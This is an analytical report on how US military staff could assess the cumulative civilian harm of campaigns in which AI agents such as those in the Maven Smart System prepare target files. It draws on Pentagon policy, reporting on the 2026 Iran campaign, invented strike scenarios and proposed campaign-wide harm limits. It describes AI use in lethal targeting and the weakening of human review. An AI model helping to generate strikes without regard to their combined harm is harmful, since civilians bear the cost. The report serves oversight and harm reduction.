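# Assessing the cumulative effects of military operations carried out with AI agents

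## Cumulative effects and the people meant to assess them

The cumulative effects of military operations are the combined effects of many operations, including harm that would not be apparent from any single one. A headquarters can judge each strike carefully and still not know what a month of strikes has done to a city and its essential services. This problem is older than artificial intelligence (AI), since any large staff divides its work. AI agents make it worse because a command that uses them can prepare far more operations than its people could by hand, and many of those operations rely on the same software and data.

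In the US military, the duty to examine civilian harm across operations rests mainly on posts and offices that the Pentagon created under the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (the Action Plan) of August 25, 2022, and its Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, of December 21, 2023. Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also used the name Department of War.

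An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. An agent assigned to find an enemy unit's fuel store might search an imagery archive, compare pictures from different dates, look through intercepted messages, write up a likely location and pass the file on. An agent workflow is a chain of such tasks divided among agents, with people approving some steps.

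### How every step can pass

US forces choose and attack targets through the joint targeting process, which all the services share. Staff start from the commander's objectives, find and vet targets, match weapons to them, obtain a decision, carry out the strike and assess the result. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have planned for in advance, and dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during operations.

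Two checks in this process directly concern civilians. A no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and schools. Under Instruction 3000.17, commands take nominations for the list from intelligence staff, allies, aid organisations and others. A collateral damage estimate predicts what a given weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian objects if used on a given target. Both checks normally work on one target at a time.

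An agent workflow fits this process well. One agent gathers the reports that point to a building, and another compares them with the command's criteria for identifying a target. Other agents draft the collateral damage estimate, search the no-strike list and propose a weapon and a time for the strike. An analyst approves the identification, a lawyer reviews the file and an officer authorises the strike. Each of these people may do the job well, but each file concerns one building, and no step in the process covers the combined effects of the strikes.

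Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a command carries out 200 agent-prepared strikes a day for 30 days, and that the estimate for each strike is 0.1 civilian deaths, or one death for every ten strikes. Over the 6,000 strikes, the command should expect 6,000 × 0.1 = 600 civilian deaths, or 20 a day, whether or not the strikes are related. Yet if deaths follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, about 90 per cent of the strikes kill no civilians, and an officer who reviews a single file and judges the strike to be low-risk is correct.

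Approval rules can make the total harder to notice. A command may require a more senior officer to approve strikes with high estimates. With any threshold above 0.1, none of the 6,000 invented strikes would have an estimate high enough to need that approval, so no particular strike would prompt the officers with the widest view of the campaign to stop and think.

The total gives the command reason to ask whether what the month achieved was worth that much harm, and whether another way of fighting would have caused less. Those questions never came up in the 6,000 separate approvals. The total does not settle whether the campaign was wrong, because the 600 deaths might or might not be lawful, depending on facts the total leaves out, and a plan with fewer strikes on larger targets might kill more people.

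### Three kinds of cumulative effect

The simplest cumulative effect is a sum of casualties. In the invented case, if the estimates are sound and the strikes independent, the total would usually fall between 550 and 650 deaths. A staff officer with a spreadsheet could forecast that range before the first strike, as long as the estimates are recorded and adding them up is someone's job.

Damage is harder to assess when the effects of strikes interact, because adding up the files on individual strikes gives the wrong answer. Suppose the water pumps in one district of the invented case can draw power from either of two lines or from diesel generators. On day 3 a strike on a radar cuts one line. On day 11 a strike on a command post cuts the other, and on day 19 a third strike burns a fuel depot that serves both enemy trucks and the generators. If each strike is assessed against the network as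 it stood before the campaign, each file will correctly show that its strike alone leaves the pumps running, yet after day 19 they stop. The illness that follows may come weeks later and some distance from any crater, so an estimate of blast and fragments would not include it. Predicting this harm requires a map of which services depend on which, and someone to update it after every strike.

The remaining kind is one faulty source used across many operations. Suppose that every estimate in the invented case relies on a population map drawn before displaced families moved into the area, and that the true figure is 0.15 deaths a strike. The command should then expect 900 deaths, but the estimates in its files add up to 600. Chance moves the total by about 25 deaths either way (the square root of 600), because high and low results largely cancel out over thousands of strikes. The faulty map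 makes the estimate 300 too low. A shared error grows in proportion to the number of strikes, while random error grows only with its square root.

A shared source can also defeat the checks. If the target identification, the no-strike search and the collateral damage estimate all draw on one database that lists a clinic as a warehouse, the three approvals are no more reliable than one. Human staffs also repeat mistakes, and the Action Plan devotes a whole objective to target misidentification and the cognitive biases behind it. But an analyst's bias mostly affects that analyst's own files, while a fault in a shared tool can affect every file in the command. One correction to the tool can also fix them all, if somebody compares enough strikes to notice the fault.

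### Why the Pentagon wrote the two documents

Before the Pentagon produced either document, the defence act for fiscal year 2019 required a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The Pentagon named that official in October 2018 and ordered work on an instruction in January 2020. On January 27, 2022, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin directed staff to write the Action Plan as well.

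The plan has 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the Pentagon spread over four phases ending with fiscal year 2025. Much of its content came from earlier reviews. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, found 61 of 68 recommendations from nine studies in the plan. According to the inspector general, those studies date from 2013 to 2022, and their publishers include the research organisation RAND, the Joint Staff and the Air Force's own inspector general.

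The Action Plan gives a military reason as well as a moral one for protecting civilians. It warns that battlefield successes "may ultimately end in strategic failure" if forces neglect the civilian environment, meaning the population and the infrastructure, services and other systems on which it depends. It also acknowledges that, as of 2022, targeting staffs had concentrated on effects on the enemy and put fewer resources into effects on civilians, that the military had no comprehensive database of civilian harm, and that its components assessed harm inconsistently. Each of these shortcomings is relevant to assessing cumulative effects, although the plan is at least as concerned with individual incidents.

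The Instruction turned much of this into standing policy. Dan Stigall, the Pentagon's director for civilian harm policy, explained in the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) that an instruction sets policy for the whole Department, assigns duties to its parts and is meant to outlast changes of personnel. Work on this one began several years before the Action Plan, and Austin approved it personally, which is unusual for such a document.

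Both Pentagon documents state policy that goes beyond the law of war, the international rules that bind armed forces in any case. The Action Plan says in a footnote that the law does not require the actions listed in the plan. The Instruction adds that nobody should read its requirements as treaty or customary law, that they give no one a right to enforce them in court, and that civilian harm does not necessarily mean anyone broke the law.

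This extra layer matters a good deal for cumulative effects. Under the law of war, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that commanders expect from it is excessive compared with the military advantage. Stigall's article for the Lieber Institute quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, under which commanders must weigh all the expected harm "incidental to the attack" but may leave out temporary disruption to civilian life. In that passage, commanders weigh harm attack by attack. The Instruction's definition of civilian harm instead covers harm resulting from "military operations", including wider damage to services. So the combined harm from 6,000 strikes, or the failure of a district's water supply after three of them, fits more easily under the policy than under the manual's rule for a single attack.

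According to the DoD Inspector General, one statute requires the Department to have a civilian casualty policy and comply fully with it, and another requires the Secretary to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Secretary can rewrite the Instruction but cannot remove either obligation without Congress. In May 2026, after commands had lost or reassigned many of the responsible staff, the inspector general concluded that the Department "may not comply" with the Instruction. Just Security goes further, reading the same report as evidence that the Department breached policy and federal law. The Secretary had announced no decision on the programme's future by April 2026. In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that part of it might return.

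### Who looks at what

The table lists the seven main roles as the Pentagon designed them. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs US operations in a region, as Central Command does, or for a function, as Cyber Command does.

| Role | Where it sits | What it looks at | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Officer (response officer) | Combatant commands, their component commands and other headquarters | Whether plans, training and exercises take civilian harm into account; convenes a working group | Mainly during preparation and planning |
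| Civilian Environment Team | Combatant commands | Population, infrastructure and services, including knock-on effects of operations | During planning and targeting |
| Red team | Combatant commands, and other commands as needed | Plans and target identifications, with an eye to bias and mistaken assumptions | Continuously, and at times as a set step before a strike |
| Civilian Harm Assessment Cell (assessment cell) | Combatant or subordinate commands | Reports of harm from inside and outside the military; patterns and trends among them | After strikes, throughout a conflict |
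| Civilian Harm Assessment and Investigation Coordinator (assessment coordinator) | Combatant commands, and other commands as needed | Progress, deadlines and recommendations of assessments and investigations | After reports of harm arrive |
| Steering Committee | Pentagon, under three senior co-chairs | Progress and obstacles in carrying out the policy | At periodic meetings |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Army, serving the whole Department | Data, trends and lessons across commands; expert help for commands | Before, during and after operations |

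No one in the table is explicitly assigned to keep a running total and tell the commander when it has grown too large. The assessment cell comes closest, because under the Instruction it analyses patterns and trends and gives the results to the staff who run current operations. But it starts from information about harm, so it can detect a pattern only after some of the damage has happened. The Civilian Environment Team works earlier. The Action Plan has it study "second- and third-order effects", which would include the failing water pumps, but does not tell it to keep track of what earlier strikes have already removed.

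The senior bodies are further removed from operations. The DoD Inspector General counted seven Steering Committee meetings between December 2022 and December 2024, or about one every four months. The hypothetical campaign could begin and end between two of them. The committee's job was to implement the plan, not to supervise strikes, so this is not a criticism of it.

The roles also differ in how securely policy establishes them. The Instruction provides for the assessment cells, the coordinator, the committee and the Center, and mentions red teaming as one way to reduce misidentification. It does not name the response officer or the Civilian Environment Team. Both rest on the Action Plan, whose last phase ended with fiscal year 2025. The team best placed to foresee interacting damage therefore has a less secure basis than the roles that look back at harm, which the Pentagon's lasting policy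 sets out in some detail.

Neither document uses the word "cumulative", but the Instruction leaves room for the idea. It allows an assessment to cover one strike, a sequence of operations in an area, or "a still broader series of operations occurring over a longer timeframe". Commands must also, to the extent practicable, adjust ongoing operations when new information about civilians calls for it. Commanders would have ample authority to have the 6,000 hypothetical strikes assessed together, but little would require them to consider doing so.

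### What counts as harm, and as an operation

The glossary of Instruction 3000.17 defines civilian harm as "civilian casualties and damage to or destruction of civilian objects" that result from military operations. A casualty is a death or a physical injury. As a matter of policy, the Department also considers other adverse effects on the population and on the infrastructure, services and systems that civilian life depends on. It does so only "to the extent practicable", and it excludes "mere inconveniences". The core definition therefore covers casualties that add up, but a command must consider a district's loss of water only as far as is practicable.

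For the same purposes, a military operation is one "involving the use of force" under rules of engagement that can result in civilian harm. The definition excludes detention, guard duty, criminal investigation and similar work outside hostilities. A strike by US forces plainly qualifies even if an agent prepared the target file, but it is less clear whether other uses of agents do.

One case is intelligence for another country's strike, as when a US AI agent produces a target file and an ally drops the bomb. The Instruction tells planners to account for the risk that US forces contribute to harm while supporting partners, but the definition does not settle whether handing over the file is itself an operation involving the use of force. Public reporting has a narrower scope. The Department of War's (2026) report on civilian casualties in 2025 covered only those the department attributed to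 US-operated weapons, so an agent workflow could supply intelligence for hundreds of partner strikes without adding to that count.

An agent might also harm civilians without bombs or missiles, for example by shutting down a telephone network through a cyber operation or jamming signals that ambulances also use. The Pentagon describes the Action Plan as relevant to "both kinetic and non-kinetic activity", that is, to bombs and missiles and also to means such as cyber operations. It planned a Civilian Environment Team, a red team and an assessment cell for Cyber Command, which suggests that it expected cyber operations to cause some harm. The Instruction, which came later and carries more authority, applies only where there is a use of force, and it does not explain when a cyber operation counts as one. It even lists non-kinetic effects among the ways a commander may spare civilians. Using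 them is often sensible for a single target, but a command that switched off one network after another instead of bombing them could do serious damage through operations that the Instruction, read strictly, does not cover.

### AI in the two documents

The Action Plan mentions AI only once, apart from the title of an office. In Action 4.n, the Pentagon asks its research chief for a report on systems that could help reduce civilian harm, and gives AI, machine learning and augmented reality as examples of emerging technologies to consider. The Instruction does not name AI, but it does refer to "existing and emerging technologies" that might help forces protect civilians. Stigall's article for the Lieber Institute similarly presents AI as something that might improve awareness of the battlefield and the identification of targets.

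All three texts describe AI as a possible aid, and none discusses whether it might cause harm or increase the number of operations. This is partly because the Pentagon issued the plan in August 2022, before AI agents of the present kind were in general use. The same duties still apply to a strike whether agents or people prepared it. The weakness is that the drafters tied those duties to what is practicable and did not address what would happen to them if a command could produce 200 target files a day. AI has also entered the review process. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff and then developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. If that assistant uses the same data as the agents that prepare the strikes, both could miss a faulty source.

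## What AI agents do in US operations, and how much

During the 2026 air campaign against Iran, US forces used AI software to sort intelligence, propose and rank targets, and match weapons to them. In public, officials and contractors have mostly described software that labels images or answers a person's request. They have said much less about AI agents that carry a targeting task through several steps. The Pentagon launched its main programme for such agents in June 2026, more than two months after the heaviest strikes. The campaign's size is therefore much better documented than the agents' role in it.

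### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (Maven) is the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The data company Palantir now builds it. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images and drone video. A user can select a target, compare the units able to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

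In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a well-regarded targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would change who could notice cumulative effects. Each of the 20 handles a larger share of the campaign and might spot a pattern that 2,000 people would miss, but also has far less time for each file.

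Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its access starting October 1, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

### Tools that answer and agents that act

Maven also contains large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Anthropic's Claude was the model in use when the Iran campaign began. CSIS used unpublished Palantir documents to identify three tools built on such models: Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides "interactive assistants" with access to data and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions without writing code. An interactive assistant may do nothing until a user asks it a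 question, so the word "agent" in a product's name is weak evidence that the product acts on its own.

Sorting intelligence is the best-documented use. The vision models run automatically, but they only label what is in a picture, and people check the labels. A former Maven technology chief said language models can also take in thousands of these detections and find patterns over time.

The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explained that commanders can request lists by type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries. In Klare's account, a person sets the criteria and the software returns a list. The software may take many steps to produce the list, but neither article describes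 them.

The software that matches weapons to targets also appears to be a tool rather than an agent, because a person chooses among the options it generates. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven finds the unit best placed to strike and generates options that include the munitions.

Damage assessment comes closest to an agent workflow. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new target lists within minutes, so the outcome of one strike influences the choice of the next. Klare doesn't say how often Central Command used it that way. If damage reports cover only the target, this process would register that a radar had stopped working but miss that a water pump had stopped too.

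How much of this counts as AI targeting is disputed. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a market analyst's commentary, argues that many writers wrongly took Claude to be the main driver of targeting, and that the organisation around the software matters more than its capabilities. That seems right for cumulative effects, because an outdated population map would distort 6,000 estimates just as much whether a simple ranking tool or an agent used it. But an agent does more work between human checks, so there are more places for an error to enter unnoticed.

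The model may also change during a campaign. In early 2026, after a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude within six months. CSIS found it unclear which models would replace Claude in Maven. Anyone comparing strikes from different weeks would need to know which model helped prepare each file.

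### Agent programmes in use, on trial and in development

In its AI strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026) set up seven projects with short deadlines. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy software and how long operational cycles take, and it directs staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, so a month-long campaign could begin with one model and end with another. A Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. These include much of Instruction 3000.17, although the memorandum does not mention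 the instruction. The unclassified text does not set a measure of civilian harm.

Agent Network formally launched in June. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials described agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. These would be agents in the full sense because they would work without waiting for a request. The department says that they do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision. It promises testing "throughout development and fielding", and its release does not indicate that any command had yet used the agents in combat.

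The Pentagon already uses AI agents widely for office work. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had deployed more than 60,000 agents. Stanley's examples are searches of the US Code and guidance on the law of armed conflict, so the number is little evidence of how much agents are used in targeting. Stanley also mentioned an agent project for warfighting that the AI office was still developing with European Command.

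Thunderforge is the best-known project for drafting plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract. Anduril and Microsoft supply parts of the system, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would receive it first. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that would simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, which is again work over several steps. The documented use is in an exercise. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* described plans to try the Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, where headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. COA-GPT, a planning tool with agents that appears in the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, is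 a research testbed.

Supervision may lag behind the use of agents. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that many defence offices were starting to deploy agents, and that keeping track of how every agent performs was a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

### The pace of the Iran campaign

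The campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to the military statements that Defense One (2026) collected. After 13 days, U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed about 6,000 targets. Later editions listed more than 11,000 after 29 days and more than 13,000 after 38.

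Those totals imply averages of about 460 targets a day in the first 13 days, 310 a day in the next 16 and 220 a day in the last nine, although rounding makes the last figure imprecise. Al-Monitor (2026) cited a somewhat higher CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled after three weeks. The invented case, at 200 strikes a day, is slower and smaller than a campaign the United States has fought. The official counts stop in April, but Turse reported that fighting resumed in July.

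It is harder to establish how much of this pace is due to AI. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling the strikes on 13,000 targets and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same statement, Stanley described a reduction "from weeks to hours" for synchronising targeting across Central Command's region. These may be two different processes, but Stanley did not explain how either was measured. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, made a similar claim about AI tools in March and added that humans would always make the final decisions. But Cooper's *Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to the Senate on the day of Stanley's testimony, recounts the campaign without mentioning Maven or AI.

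CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison does not separate the software's effect from the effects of the number of aircraft and missiles in the region or the targets planners had listed before the war.

### Targets, strikes, munitions and agent actions

Central Command's figures for the same 38 days use different units. Its fact sheet lists more than 13,000 targets. Admiral Cooper reported over 13,500 strikes and more than 10,200 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). When asked at a Senate hearing in May how many schools US forces had bombed, he gave a count of 13,629 munitions, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school.

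A target is a thing or person that the command wants to affect, a strike is an attack on a target, and a munition is a single weapon, such as a bomb or missile. One target may need several strikes, and one strike may use several munitions, but Central Command's numbers come to barely more than one munition per target. Either most targets received a single weapon, which would be surprising for factories and headquarters, or the command counts each aim point as a separate target. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* gives some support to the second explanation by reporting that the count included individual launchers and radar arrays as well as whole installations.

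Officials also use "target" and "strike" loosely. The White House counted 1,450 industrial targets, according to Klare, while Cooper reported more than 1,450 strikes on weapons factories. The flight figures are also hard to reconcile. U.S. Central Command listed more than 11,000 combat flights by day 29, more than the number of sorties Cooper gave for all 38 days.

An agent action is a different kind of unit, a step in office work such as searching a database or drafting a paragraph. If agents in the invented case prepare three files for every strike and take 40 steps on each file, the command's 200 strikes a day would involve 600 files and 24,000 agent actions. A single action, such as re-ranking the whole target list, could affect hundreds of files, and the count of strikes does not include files that go unused.

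What a reviewer can find out depends on the unit counted. A total of munitions is not enough to forecast casualties, which requires the estimate for each strike. It also doesn't show how widely a faulty map has been used, which requires knowing every file that relied on the map, including files that nobody has acted on yet. Nor is it enough to foresee the failure of a water system, which requires the location and function of each thing hit.

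### One target, from detection to damage report

The following target, from the invented case, is a warehouse that the enemy may be using to store drones. The steps resemble functions that Maven's builders and users have described, but the use of agents at most steps is assumed, as is everything about the people.

| Step | What the software does | Who approves | What that person sees | What that person does not see |
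|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A vision model marks trucks outside the warehouse | Image analyst | The marked pictures and their labels | Unmarked pictures, including some of families arriving on foot |
| Identification | An agent searches reports and writes the case that the building holds drones | Intelligence officer | The summary and the reports it cites | Reports the agent left out; the single informant behind two of the cited reports |
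| Ranking | An agent places the warehouse 14th on a list of 600 | Targeting officer | The list, with a short reason for each place | How many of the 600 files depend on the same database |
| Weapon and estimate | Agents propose a bomb, search the no-strike list and estimate 0.1 civilian deaths | Weapons planner and lawyer | The estimate and a search with no match | The age of the population map; the day's other 199 estimates |
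| Authorisation | An agent condenses the file to one page | Officer with authority to strike | The page and the earlier approvals | Doubts that the summary dropped; power lines that earlier strikes cut nearby |
| Damage review | An agent compares pictures from before and after | Damage analyst | A collapsed roof | Who was inside; what the district has lost so far |

All of the earlier approvals draw on material that the same software selected, so they are less independent than they may look to the officer who authorises the strike. The real chain may also be shorter. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, an officer using Maven reviews the recommendations and then either authorises the strike or forwards the file for further approval.

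However, a shared platform could make total expected deaths easier to see. Stanley has said that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) records that the center has developed a civilian layer for Maven's map. If one program now holds every estimate, a single query could total the expected deaths for a day or a district, but someone would still have to run it and have the authority to act on the result.

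Time is the other constraint. Staff have traditionally planned each day's air sorties over a 72-hour cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests AI could allow the military to reconsider that cycle. A shorter cycle helps against moving targets, but it would also leave less time for someone outside the approval chain to look at the next day's targets as a group.

### Numbers the Pentagon has not published

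The Pentagon has not said publicly whether AI agents, rather than simpler tools, prepared any target files for the Iran campaign, or how many. It also has not published how many recommendations people rejected or how long they spent on each. Al-Monitor reported that the department and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Central Command had nothing to add when Turse asked in July about munitions and investigations.

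Without those numbers, the assurance that humans make every decision is difficult to test. Klare cites a Chatham House researcher's worry that approval could become a formality if officers trust the machine too much. A high approval rate combined with review times of a few seconds would be much stronger evidence of this than a high approval rate alone, which could just mean that the files were good. Outsiders also cannot tell whether AI contributed to a given mistake, and its role in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day remains unclear.

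Some of the missing data probably exists. The January strategy requires the AI office to measure operational cycle times for its projects, including Agent Network. Such software can also log when a person opens a file and when they approve it.

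## Before operations: mapping civilian life and setting cumulative limits

To judge the combined harm of a campaign, a command needs to understand civilian life before the first strike and have some idea of how much harm would be too much. Under the Action Plan, a Civilian Environment Team helps commands understand civilian life, but commanders largely decide the limit on harm. Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17 requires mission orders to include objectives for protecting civilians, but the planning procedures do not call for a figure at which operations should slow or stop.

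### How a Civilian Environment Team works

Objective 4 of the Action Plan puts intelligence analysts in the same small team as civil engineers and specialists in infrastructure, urban systems and "human terrain", a military term for an area's people and their social ties. When an analyst knows which building an enemy unit occupies, an engineer on the team may know what else depends on the substation next door.

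The team can use some information that others collect. The Department of Defense planned for one producer within defence intelligence to maintain a baseline description of the population, infrastructure and services in each area. It also wanted its main intelligence databases to include the locations and movements of aid organisations. The team adds open sources and information from civil society and foreign governments. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, written for the research organisation CNA by Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), suggests using city maps and consulting regional experts and community leaders, who often know whether people still use a building. It also warns that public material may show where infrastructure is but not how its parts depend on each other.

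The Action Plan requires the team's products to cover second- and third-order effects but does not fix their format. They could include a population map, a diagram of the power network or a short note on a proposed target. If a strike destroys a substation, the damage is the first-order effect, the hospital's loss of power is the second, and deaths among patients on ventilators are the third. In *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) call second- and third-order harm indirect or reverberating, and stress that militaries need data on damaged infrastructure and interrupted services as well as on casualties.

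The team can influence a campaign during planning and during targeting. The Instruction requires staff to consider civilians at all seven planning steps, from initiation to the written order, and to include civilian harm among the criteria for comparing courses of action. At this stage, the team could point out that one plan depends on dozens of strikes around a city's power network and another does not. During targeting, it can tell officers what a particular substation supplies, but by then the commander has fewer options, usually to drop the target, delay the strike or change the weapon.

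The Department of War records one use in a real campaign. Central Command brought team analysts into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, but the department does not describe what the analysts changed.

Lewis and colleagues consider the planned role too narrow. Earlier US efforts produced useful knowledge that was not shared widely enough. In Iraq, Civil Affairs troops, who work with local populations, mapped sewers, water and electricity for individual brigades, but many officers who made decisions about strikes never saw the results. The Army also attached social scientists to brigades under its Human Terrain System, which cost about $725 million before the Army cancelled it in 2014. A team that writes papers only for its own headquarters could have the same problem, so the CNA study recommends that the teams also oversee the entry of civilian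 data into command systems.

This is a lot of work for the staff who remain. The Intercept (2026) reported that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The DoD Inspector General found that the department's components had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025.

### Three substations and one hospital

Suppose a hospital in the invented case can run on any one of three substations, A, B or C, each of which also powers an enemy site. For simplicity, the hospital has no generators. A different reviewer handles each strike. The reviewer for A sees that B and C could each supply the hospital, and approves the strike. The reviewer for B relies on A and C, and the reviewer for C relies on A and B. Each reviewer would be right if the other two strikes did not happen. All three strikes go ahead, and the hospital loses power.

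The usual checks would not catch this. The hospital is on the no-strike list, but none of the strikes targets it, and a collateral damage estimate for each substation covers blast and fragments. A map that correctly marks all four sites would not help either, because the reviewers would still have to know how the sites connect.

They need a dependency record, which lists each essential service, every source it can run on and the state of each source. For this hospital it might look like this:

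| Time | Substation A | Substation B | Substation C | Sources left if every listed strike goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | Working | Working | Working | 3 |
| Day 6, after the first strike | Destroyed | Working | Working | 2 |
| Day 7, morning | Destroyed | Strike approved | Working | 1 |
| Day 7, afternoon | Destroyed | Strike approved | Strike proposed | 0 |

The last two rows show why a map of damage is not enough, even if staff update it every hour. On the afternoon of day 7, satellite pictures would still show B working, so a reviewer who relied on them would conclude that the hospital could lose C and keep its power. The record has to mark B as unavailable from the moment an officer approves the strike on B. In a command that prepares 200 strikes a day, many files are open at once, so such overlaps would be routine.

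The record could also change the legal review. According to Chatham House (2018), the harm weighed in reviewing an attack is whatever harm the attacker could reasonably foresee, including disease. On that view, a reviewer who knows that A has gone and B is about to go can foresee what a strike on C would do to patients, and must take it into account. The combined harm then counts entirely against the last strike, even if C matters far more to the enemy than A did. The law is less helpful when casualties simply add up, because a strike estimated to cause 0.1 deaths has the same estimate whether it is the first of the campaign or the 6,000th.

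### Choosing what to limit

A command could deal with that sum by setting a campaign-wide limit on expected deaths, the loss of services or the number of strikes in one area. The Instruction does not prescribe any such limit, so the table sets out possible designs, using invented figures throughout.

| Limit | Who would set it | How staff would count | What would happen at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
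| 300 expected civilian deaths in the campaign | The combatant commander, with the Secretary's agreement, because the figure reflects how much harm the campaign's aims could justify | Add the estimates in all approved files, and subtract those for cancelled strikes | Strikes that put civilians at risk pause until the commander has reviewed the campaign and decided whether to continue |
| Every hospital keeps at least two sources of power | The combatant commander, on the Civilian Environment Team's advice | Check each proposed strike against the dependency record | The file goes to the commander, who can refuse the strike or delay it until engineers restore another source |
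| 50 strikes in one district in any seven days | The commander responsible for operations in that area | Count approved strikes by location | New strikes in the district wait while the team checks conditions there |

With 200 strikes a day and 0.1 expected deaths a strike, the command would reach its limit of 300 expected deaths at the end of day 15. The period the limit covers matters as much as the number. If the limit were instead 25 expected deaths a day, the command would never reach it, because it expects 20 a day, and the month would still end with 600 expected deaths. The count also depends on accurate estimates. If staff used the outdated population map and the true figure were 0.15 deaths a strike, about 450 people would have died by the time the recorded total reached 300.

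The rule on hospital power would refer the second substation strike to the commander while the hospital still had two power sources. It does not rely on casualty estimates, but it needs an accurate dependency record, and it would not flag a campaign that killed many people while leaving the power on.

A limit on the number of strikes in one area doesn't require casualty estimates or knowledge of the power network, so it would still work if the population map were wrong. But it is crude. Fifty strikes on an isolated depot may do less harm than one on a substation, and if the substation is outside the district it serves, the strike would not count toward that district's limit. Because each type of limit depends on different data, a command that used two types would be less exposed to errors in any one source.

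Senior officers already accept that the duty to protect civilians extends beyond individual strikes. In a May 26 memo that Breaking Defense (2026) viewed, the head of Central Command wrote that the duty applies "at every echelon", starting with the campaign plan. A campaign-wide limit would make that principle measurable.

### Israel's daily limit in October 2023

On October 8, 2023, the day after the Hamas-led attack, the Israeli military's high command ordered that strikes in Gaza could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). The military removed this cumulative limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

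This account comes from a New York Times investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their content. A news summary in ThePrint also mentions the removal of the limit but attributes it to the Times, so it does not independently confirm the account. In reply to the Times, the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7 and said that its methods had consistently followed the law.

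Officials described the limit as a precaution to cap the number of strikes each day. Under an order of October 7, mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in a single strike, so 25 strikes at that level would have reached the daily limit of 500. Israel went on to fire nearly 30,000 munitions in seven weeks, or about 600 a day. At that pace, the limit would have allowed fewer than one endangered civilian per munition on average. Keeping the limit would probably have forced the military to strike less often or choose its targets more strictly.

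Even if the limit had stayed in place, it would not have capped the campaign's total. Over 30 days, it allowed strikes to endanger 15,000 people. This figure counts people at risk, not expected deaths. As in the invented case, a daily limit slows the harm without alerting anyone to the month's total.

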